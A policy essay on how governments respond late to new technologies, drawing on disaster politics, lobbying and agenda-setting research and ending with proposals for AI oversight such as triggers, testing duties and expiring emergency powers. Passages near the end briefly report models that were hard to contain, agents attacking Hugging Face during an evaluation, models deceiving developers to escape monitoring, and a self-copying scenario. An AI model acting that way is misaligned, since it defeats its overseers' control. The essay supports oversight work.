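In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of the move fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think a centre close to the president will get more attention and money. Attention would help, since a warning does little if nobody senior hears it. But extra money won't make up for secrecy, since NIST's work on encryption and face matching was useful to outsiders largely because it was public. Some of the work is still open to the public, as NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

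Britain has the opposite problem, with plenty of expertise but no power to make companies follow its advice. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should govern most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later ministers were still considering how to make organisations report serious AI incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government has made better use of its expertise on its own systems, where two pilots using advanced AI models helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses.

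The EU can fine model developers but has only a small unit to evaluate their models. None of the three governments combines a well-staffed team, a stable legal footing and the power to act on the team's findings.

### Nobody knew, nobody had the power, nobody had the staff

A government that doesn't understand a technology looks the same from outside as one that understands it but lacks authority or staff, because both go years without a working rule. The paperwork usually shows the difference. Officials who know about a problem but lack the authority to act write to someone else about it, as San Francisco's lawyers did when they warned the state about traffic in 2013. An agency with authority but too few staff misses deadlines for work it has already begun.

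| Case | Nobody knew | Nobody had the power | Nobody had the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridesharing, United States | How much traffic the cars would add | San Francisco could not limit the fleet | |
| Drones, United States | | FAA over hobbyists; local police over dangerous drones | FAA drone office |
| Embryo research, Britain | Whether the research would help patients | Voluntary authority could not stop a project | |
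| Embryo editing, China | | No real penalties; weak control of private funding | |
| Facial recognition, United States | How police used the software | NIST could test it but not restrict it | |
| Encryption, United States | | | Too few experts and too little money for migration |
| Language models, EU | | No duties on model developers until 2025 | Small evaluation unit |
| AI hacking ability, United States | When the jump would come | No law written for AI models | CISA |

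British embryo research was the only case in which the government waited mainly for knowledge. In the other cases, the missing facts were narrower, and governments could often have collected them. In 2021, for example, GAO found that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside facial recognition systems their employees were using, which they could have found out without a scientific breakthrough. Few of these governments can therefore use Collingridge's dilemma as an excuse.

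Some of this may be hindsight. When a technology causes trouble, people can find someone who predicted it, and they forget the predictions that were wrong. San Francisco's lawyers were right about traffic, but their warning about taxi services for disabled passengers is harder to judge. Even so, a government can check which software its police have bought without having to forecast correctly.

Lack of power is the most common problem in the table, and it usually arose because a legislature had given the job to a body responsible for something else. California's utilities commission was responsible for passengers but not traffic, and the FAA for safety but not privacy. NIST measured the accuracy of face-matching software but had no say over its use. Each did roughly what its mandate required. Hiring more people would not have solved the problem at any of them, and new powers would not have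 helped the agencies that were replacing old encryption too slowly.

Some delays fit none of the three columns. British ministers were slow to legislate for the police powers over drones that they had announced, and even slower to replace the watchlist rules that the court had faulted in Bridges. Many American states never required independent evidence before an arrest based on a face match. These governments delayed even though they had the knowledge, authority and staff to draft a short law.

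## Political incentives and agenda-setting

When a government has the knowledge, authority and staff to write a short law and still takes years, the most likely reason is political. Preparing for a harm takes money and attention now, and if the preparation works, nobody sees what it prevented.

### What voters reward

In the best-known study of this, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in nearly every US county to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and firefighter training. Because they followed each county over time, lasting differences between counties cannot explain their results.

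Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending won no measurable support, even when a project began and finished within one presidential term. Governments spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

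Preparedness was much the better investment. The regression implies that an extra 1 per cent of preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks with interest (a factor of 1.17 over four years) and wear (1.26), so the lifetime value is

$$\frac{7.37}{1.17 \times 1.26 - 1} \approx 15.5.$$

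Healy and Malhotra round this to about $15, but people quote that figure with too much confidence. Given the standard error, the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project might save less.

Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. They may therefore be less short-sighted than the paper's title suggests, and may simply prefer direct payments to public works. That preference would still work against early rules on a technology, because such rules don't give anyone a direct payment.

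Voters may even be acting rationally when they re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention. In the model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters cannot see politicians' motives, so a large prevention budget might come from a careful leader or from one who wants to enrich his friends. Voters therefore re-elect incumbents they know are underspending, and would punish one who spent more.

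In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent would do the reverse. When respondents rated imaginary governors, raising prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending, even though respondents were told that taxes would go up and other programmes would shrink. The paper also examines real votes. It found that 82 per cent of state referendums on disaster preparedness had passed, compared with 75 per cent of referendums in general, but only eleven were on preparedness, so the gap amounts to less than one referendum.

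Both findings can be true. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had spent, while real voters rarely hear about a flood barrier until it fails. The survey shows what voters would reward if they knew about it, but a politician deciding what to do this year has more reason to care about the election data, which show what voters reward in practice.

Politicians also misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a national survey experiment, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. State legislators, however, were more willing to spend on relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Nicholas Short, one of the survey researchers, tells officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that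 preparedness spending is unlikely to provoke a backlash if it is not wasteful, both parties back it and someone explains its purpose. Those conditions would be hard for a new rule on AI to meet.

Two recent studies of real programmes help to show when preparation wins votes. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that Mexico City neighbourhoods where households received help with water shortages voted more for the party that ran the scheme than similar neighbourhoods that did not. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that this brought incumbents no overall gain, and only a modest one where people had previously had little trouble with insurance. Voters seem to reward preparation that they can notice at home, provided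 that it looks big enough for the problem, and few technology rules meet either condition.

### Concentrated costs and dispersed benefits

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this to regulation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorting policies by whom they burden and whom they benefit. His scheme fits some of the technologies well.

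| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Taxi firms against Uber | Safety duties for AI developers |
| **Many people pay a little** | Old limits on the number of taxis | Replacing federal encryption |

Wilson thought that a law that benefits everyone but costs a few firms a lot usually needs a skilled advocate who can rouse the public, often after a scandal. His scheme also explains why the encryption standards met so little resistance. It does not account for companies that organise the scattered beneficiaries themselves, as Uber did when it got its riders to lobby for it.

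POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. That is three quarters of what Congress allowed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, for the whole fiscal year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the same quarter. These totals include lobbying on other issues, such as chips, contracts and antitrust, so they overstate spending on safety rules.

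Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

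Political money backs both sides of the debate over AI regulation, contrary to the AI safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, whom POGO quotes as saying that "all of the money" opposes regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

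Candidates backed by AI money also did badly in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Her count combines AI with cryptocurrency, which spent about twice as much, so it is weak evidence about AI alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

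Lobbyists may still get their way on issues voters aren't following. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins when the public isn't following an issue and often loses when the issue becomes prominent. In private talks over a clause that hardly any voter had heard of, the White House cut its planned review of new AI models from 90 days to 30 after industry objections. Election results are a poor measure of lobbyists' influence over such decisions.

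### Windows, bursts and disasters

Lobbying affects what a law contains, but most problems never get as far as a bill. The political scientist John Kingdon spent four years in the late 1970s asking people in Washington which health and transport issues they were working on and why. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and improve proposals for years, often before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the public mood.

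A law becomes likely when someone joins a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics during what Kingdon calls a policy window. Elections and crises open these windows, which close quickly. A window may close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, the officials who cared leave, another crisis arrives, or nobody has a workable proposal. The idea is useful but hard to disprove, since an observer can nearly always find a window after a law has passed. Its sharper prediction is that a government without a proposal will waste its chance.

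In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy can change little for years and then change abruptly. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of officials, committees and companies that share a view of the subject. Policy changes abruptly when outsiders draw wide attention to an issue by spreading a different view or taking it to a court or another level of government. Their main example is American nuclear power. Promoters of the industry ran its regulation for two decades, but press coverage had turned hostile years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident's role in the industry's decline is overstated.

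Baumgartner and Jones found that government budgets go through many tiny changes and more huge ones than chance would produce. A government that behaves like this will tend to underreact to a technology and then overreact. Some American cities did roughly that with facial recognition, ignoring it for years and then rushing to ban it.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of congressional deadlock over oil pollution. Earthquakes also led to policy, partly because a community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready after each one. Hurricanes did more damage, but no comparable community pressed for prevention, and Congress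 mostly responded with relief.

A disaster doesn't persuade everyone, either. The 2035 Initiative's *Wildfires make Democrats but not Republicans more likely to vote* summarises Hazlett and Mildenberger's 2020 study of ballot measures on climate policy. Living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire raised support for the measures by 5 to 6 percentage points, but almost entirely in Democratic areas. An AI disaster might similarly strengthen existing opinions, especially if the parties have taken sides by then.

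### The 1938 drug law

In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration and its allies wrote a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906. Drug makers and newspapers that depended on medicine advertising fought it, and Congress still had not passed it four years later. Then a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children, in the autumn of 1937.

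The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. When Elixir Sulfanilamide killed patients in 1937, officials could seize it only because its maker had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin trace how the 1938 act came about in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007).

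The deaths pushed forward a bill that already had a sponsor, supporters and years of negotiation behind it. They also prompted its most important clause, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and let them go ahead after 60 days unless the agency objected. A draft bill is therefore worth having even if it addresses a slightly different danger, because legislators can add a clause much faster than they can write a whole bill.

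After a disaster, legislators may pass whatever bill is already drafted, even if it was written for a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over their prices, and his bill was failing when Americans learned in the summer of 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed the bill that October without most of his pricing provisions. Its most famous clause required proof that drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The clause was a good one, but another disaster could just as easily lead Congress to pass a bad one.

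### Why officials discount warnings

Officials could write drafts before a disaster if they took warnings seriously, and research on military surprise helps explain why they often don't. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed that American intelligence had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but they were mixed in with far more signs pointing elsewhere. The right signs are obvious only in hindsight. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts argued that leaders who receive warnings cause more failures than the analysts who write them. He also argued that the usual remedy of having analysts warn more readily backfires. They miss fewer attacks, but they also raise more false alarms, so leaders stop listening.

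In the spring of 1973, Israel's army mobilised at some expense for an Egyptian attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence had advised against mobilising, and because he had been right, his reassurances carried more weight in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

Tornado warnings allow a better measurement because there are thousands of them. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American areas with different false-alarm rates and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Residents discounted the warnings even though they had more at stake personally than most ministers do.

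False alarms can also damage officials' careers. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu strain thought to resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis in a few hundred people, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

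Blame for acting too late works differently. Suppose a warning has a chance $p$ of being right, and an official faces blame $A$ for acting on a false alarm and blame $L$ for letting a real harm happen. Let $q$ be the chance that the harm arrives while the official is still in the job. Acting is then the safer choice for the official's career when

$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,A.$$

Suppose blame for acting too late is five times as bad for an official as blame for acting unnecessarily. If any harm would come while the official is still in office, the official should act once the probability of harm passes about 17 per cent. If the official has only a one in five chance of still being in office when the harm comes, that threshold rises to 50 per cent, even though the harm to society is the same whoever is in office.

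The incentive is even worse when a successful precaution looks like a false alarm. The official then gets blame $A$ whether or not the warning was right, so the condition becomes $p\,q\,L > A$. With the same numbers, it fails for any $p$ below 100 per cent, and at 100 per cent the official only breaks even. Politicians may well weigh decisions this way. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that they care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Early rules also create identifiable losers, such as a company that cannot launch, whereas several governments can share the blame for late rules.

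Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that officials stopped, and finds that general warnings about a rising threat seldom help. Officials act when they have precise information about what will happen and are willing to listen. Shor's algorithm was a precise warning, while a chart of improving AI test scores is closer to a general one.

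### Gatwick and the embryo law

The drone closure at Gatwick fits these theories well. It was a focusing event that made a problem ministers already knew about urgent. They were able to widen the no-fly zone while the policy window was open because that only required amending existing rules. The new police powers needed an Act of Parliament, and Brexit and a general election took up most of 2019, so the window closed before one could pass.

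Britain's 1990 embryo law does not fit Birkland's theory, because no disaster came before it. Kingdon's streams still describe some of what happened. The Warnock report gave Parliament a detailed proposal well in advance, and the prospect of preventing inherited disease shifted attention from what scientists might do to embryos to how they might help families. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of change in image. The issue stayed alive without a disaster partly because ministers had commissioned a public report and had to reply to it, and partly because Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban the research. A hostile bill can have some of the same effect as a disaster if the people it threatens would accept regulation as the lesser evil.

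### Whether worry is enough

Americans have been uneasy about AI for some time. The Pew Research Center found that the share more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pew reported that views of data centres, which house AI computers, had become more negative by September 2026.

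Congress has not responded in proportion to public worry about AI. Its members have introduced at least 99 AI bills this session, according to an American Action Forum count cited in POGO's report, but none has become a general law on the safety of advanced models. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them quickly. Teenage victims had testified about what classmates had done to them, and hardly anyone would defend the practice. The public was probably no more worried about fake images than about AI in general, but this problem had identifiable victims and a simple remedy.

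*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared surveys on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did next. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for rich people and interest groups. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. The 43 per cent figure does not depend on that dispute, and it is a reason not to expect a proposal to pass merely because it is popular.

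Public concern had much more effect when people could vote directly on what worried them. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, Stan reports, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Data centres have neighbours who see the electricity bill, whereas testing AI models involves no local cost and no obvious place to object, so these votes are poor evidence that the public would press as hard for testing.

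So far, worry about AI has done more to stop federal laws than to pass them. The clearest example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against blocking state AI laws, though governors and attorneys general from both parties had also lobbied against the measure. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, so some politicians may now think opposing the industry is the safer choice.

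## Turning early AI capability signals into timely policy

If more politicians come to see opposing the AI industry as the safer choice, they will still need to pass laws in time. The time they have depends on how long a dangerous ability stays with the few companies that can build the best models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner measures this adaptation buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability to when almost anyone who wants it can get it.

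### Why abilities spread

The best model costs more to train each year, so a government can follow the frontier by watching the few companies with enough computing to reach it. But once one company reaches a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024.

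The ability needed to help a novice hack a power grid is fixed, so its price falls in the same way. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore opposes trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists indefinitely, but supports delaying its spread while defenders prepare. Better forecasting also gives defenders more time by letting them start earlier. The strategy could still fail if someone found a technique that suddenly made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience adapting to misused tools but none dealing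 with machines more capable than people.

### How long the buffer lasts

Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $C_0$ now, an attacker can afford $C_1$, and the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the attacker has to wait

$$t=\frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln r}$$

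years. A task that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in about 1.8 years, or 21 months. A law that took two years to pass would come a few months too late.

Other estimates differ. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall in prices for frontier models at 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, cited in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

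| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time from $10,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 24 to 34 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | 9- to 900-fold | 8 to 25 months |

Estimates of how fast AI costs are falling depend even on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fitted data from one coding test in three ways and got halving times between 1.0 and 2.4 months. Over a year, costs would fall 30-fold at the slowest of these rates and 3,000-fold at the fastest.

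All these figures measure the price of using a model. A company can lower that price while keeping the model on its own servers, where it can monitor for misuse and block users. The buffer ends when people can get the capability without that supervision, usually by downloading an open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. The cost of training a model from scratch falls much more slowly, about threefold a year, so an attacker with no suitable model to download would wait more than four years for that cost to fall a hundredfold.

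An attack also requires more than a model that scores well on tests, including targets, some skill and, for biological weapons, a laboratory. The 21 months is therefore a middle estimate, and a government would do better to plan for a buffer of one to three years.

### What changes while a bill is in Congress

METR measures AI by the length of task, counted in human working time, that it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. AISI, the British testing institute, uses the same measure with an 80 per cent rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/3.6}$ over $T$ months, which is about 100 during a two-year bill and about 1.5 during the 60 days President Trump's June order gave officials to write a review process.

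The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's estimates for hacking tasks were 8 months and then 4.7 months.

| Time the government takes | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 18 months | 5-fold | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 years | 8-fold | 34-fold | 100-fold |

All three columns show that officials who act within 60 days are dealing with roughly the models they studied, while a bill that takes two years to pass will apply to very different ones.

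The exact multiples are less reliable. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a 100-fold increase would mean tasks that take a person about 16 months. Few tests of that length exist, and METR acknowledges in its title that the ability is getting harder to measure. The same trend would bring a 30,000-fold increase over the four and a half years that the FAA needed for its small-drone rule. That would mean tasks that take one person more than 400 years, a forecast nobody could check.

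METR's tasks are also mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study in which none of six leading models, tested on the group's own tasks, met the standard it sets for its employees. A 100-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete therefore doesn't mean 100 times the economic effect or danger.

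A law that lists specific AI abilities would go out of date quickly on any of these estimates, but one that creates duties and names an official to update the details would last longer. Britain's 1990 embryo law covered CRISPR because it required a licence for work on embryos, whatever the technique.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

The strongest AI models now appear to be in the period between demonstration and mass rollout. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release the strongest ones. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

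The Axios report is good evidence that such models exist but much weaker evidence of what they can do, because it relies on employees' judgment rather than published tests. It is still an earlier warning than the government had before Mythos Preview. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would postpone mass rollout. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July attack on Hugging Face supports that, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out during an evaluation.

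Officials have some ways to learn more about advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has agreements that let it examine unreleased models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

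The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is the best-known general guide to using the time between a technology's demonstration and its mass rollout. It recommends building shared values into innovation, gathering foresight and other strategic intelligence, involving the public, keeping regulation agile and cooperating across borders. These aims are sensible, but a minister who adopted all five would still have to decide who acts, on what evidence and by what date.

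### Testing and reporting

The simplest way to get that evidence is to make developers test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. The EU and California already require some of this, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, but developers in Britain and the United States can still choose whether to take part in government testing.

Duties that begin at release would miss the models Axios described. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, makes this criticism of a Senate bill to set up an evaluation programme. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, it argues that without disclosure before training or internal use, the government cannot know what abilities companies are creating. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST track how much of the work of building AI is shifting to AI itself. A sponsor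 quoted by the office of Rep. Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on this, but the measurements would come from companies that already work with federal evaluators.

Which incidents officials hear about depends on how the law defines an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026. The draft counted some incidents in which nobody was hurt, while the state laws generally require harm. Unlike the draft, the state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A good law would include both near misses and deceptive models, because officials need these early signs.

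The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. IFP's highest estimate of the cost of a fully equipped CAISI is $84 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's figures.

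Tests also miss capabilities, because a patient user with better tools may get more out of a model than the testers did. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a prepared response. It lets a legislature debate the response before an emergency without having to predict when the emergency will come. AI companies have adopted voluntary triggers, often called if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these commitments bind only the company that makes them. Thresholds differ so much between developers that outsiders can't compare them, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend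 on what its rivals verifiably do.

American bank law has had statutory triggers since 1991. Regulators had kept failing institutions open during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, hoping they would recover, so Congress required officials to take set steps as a bank's capital fell below fixed levels. The last step is closure, normally within 90 days of the bank reaching the lowest level. A 2011 GAO review found that banks that went through these steps and then failed had cost the insurance fund about as much, relative to their size, as other failed banks. Capital usually falls after a bank's loans have gone bad, so the triggers came too late.

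An AI trigger needs to fire early enough for the response to finish. Suppose officials decide that a model able to do 100-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous, and that preparing hospitals and utilities takes six months. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger belongs at

$$100 \times 2^{-6/3.6} \approx 31 \text{ hours}.$$

If progress slows to a doubling every 8 months, the same trigger fires 13 months ahead and the government finishes preparing seven months early. If the doubling time shortens to 2.4 months, the trigger fires only four months ahead and the government finishes two months late. The 100-hour figure is invented, and choosing the real one is the hard part. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations.

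Writing a trigger into law costs almost nothing, but Congress needs to approve money for the response in advance. If it only begins debating the budget once the threshold is reached, the trigger saves little time.

### Early access for defenders

Under both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409, selected defenders get a model before the public does. Bernardi and colleagues list three points at which society can reduce harm after an AI capability has spread. In their example of criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents so that a thief learns little. Early access mostly helps at the second point, by letting defenders find and fix weaknesses before an attack.

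Toner suggests going beyond handing out the model, with measures such as a large campaign to help infrastructure operators rework their security, incentives to put the newest abilities into widely used defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack. Toner adds that these are sketches from someone who isn't a security expert.

Early access for selected partners makes everyone else wait, including researchers and small businesses with legitimate uses. It also gives those partners a commercial advantage, so published criteria for choosing them matter. Early access works badly when the defenders who most need it can't use it, as CISA's experience with Mythos Preview showed. Security updates can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then look for organisations that have not installed the update. A 30-day head start does little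 for a hospital that takes six months to update its systems.

### Emergency powers that expire

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models by stretching an export-control law. Six days later, members of Congress from both parties wrote to the department to ask for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five senators were still asking which legal powers the administration meant to use and which officials would decide on a model's release (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A statute would settle those questions before the next emergency.

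An expiry date limits the damage if a government misuses its power to suspend AI models. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk summarises it, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lapsed after about 45 days. A final order would have lasted up to 90 days and could have been renewed. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can handle grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days, so it is reasonable to require fresh evidence from officials that often.

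An expiry date can fail to make Congress replace a temporary rule, or it can end a power that nearly everyone supports. Every year, Congress has renewed its ban on reviewing edited embryos without writing a replacement. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme under which CISA inspected high-risk chemical plants, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. A safer design would make the power permanent and have each order issued under it expire automatically.

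Officials also need a company that can carry out the order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers can easily meet this requirement while a model runs only on their own servers, but they cannot meet it once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

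### Drafts and crisis plans

The 1938 drug law shows the value of having a bill written before a disaster. A crisis plan can prepare the executive branch in a similar way. It needs to specify who will act, with what legal power and with what staff.

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this approach works poorly for AI. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

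Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and disaster management. Here a "capability" is something a government can do. They start with a varied set of scenarios, such as an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. For each one, a planner asks which powers and skills the government would need and whether it could improvise them in time. They chose the scenarios by combining opposites, such as intended and unintended harm, to keep favourite fears from dominating. American disaster planners skipped that step in the 2000s, and 12 of their 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism.

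The pilot covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and hacking. The team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities across 28 scenarios. It judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 would fail.

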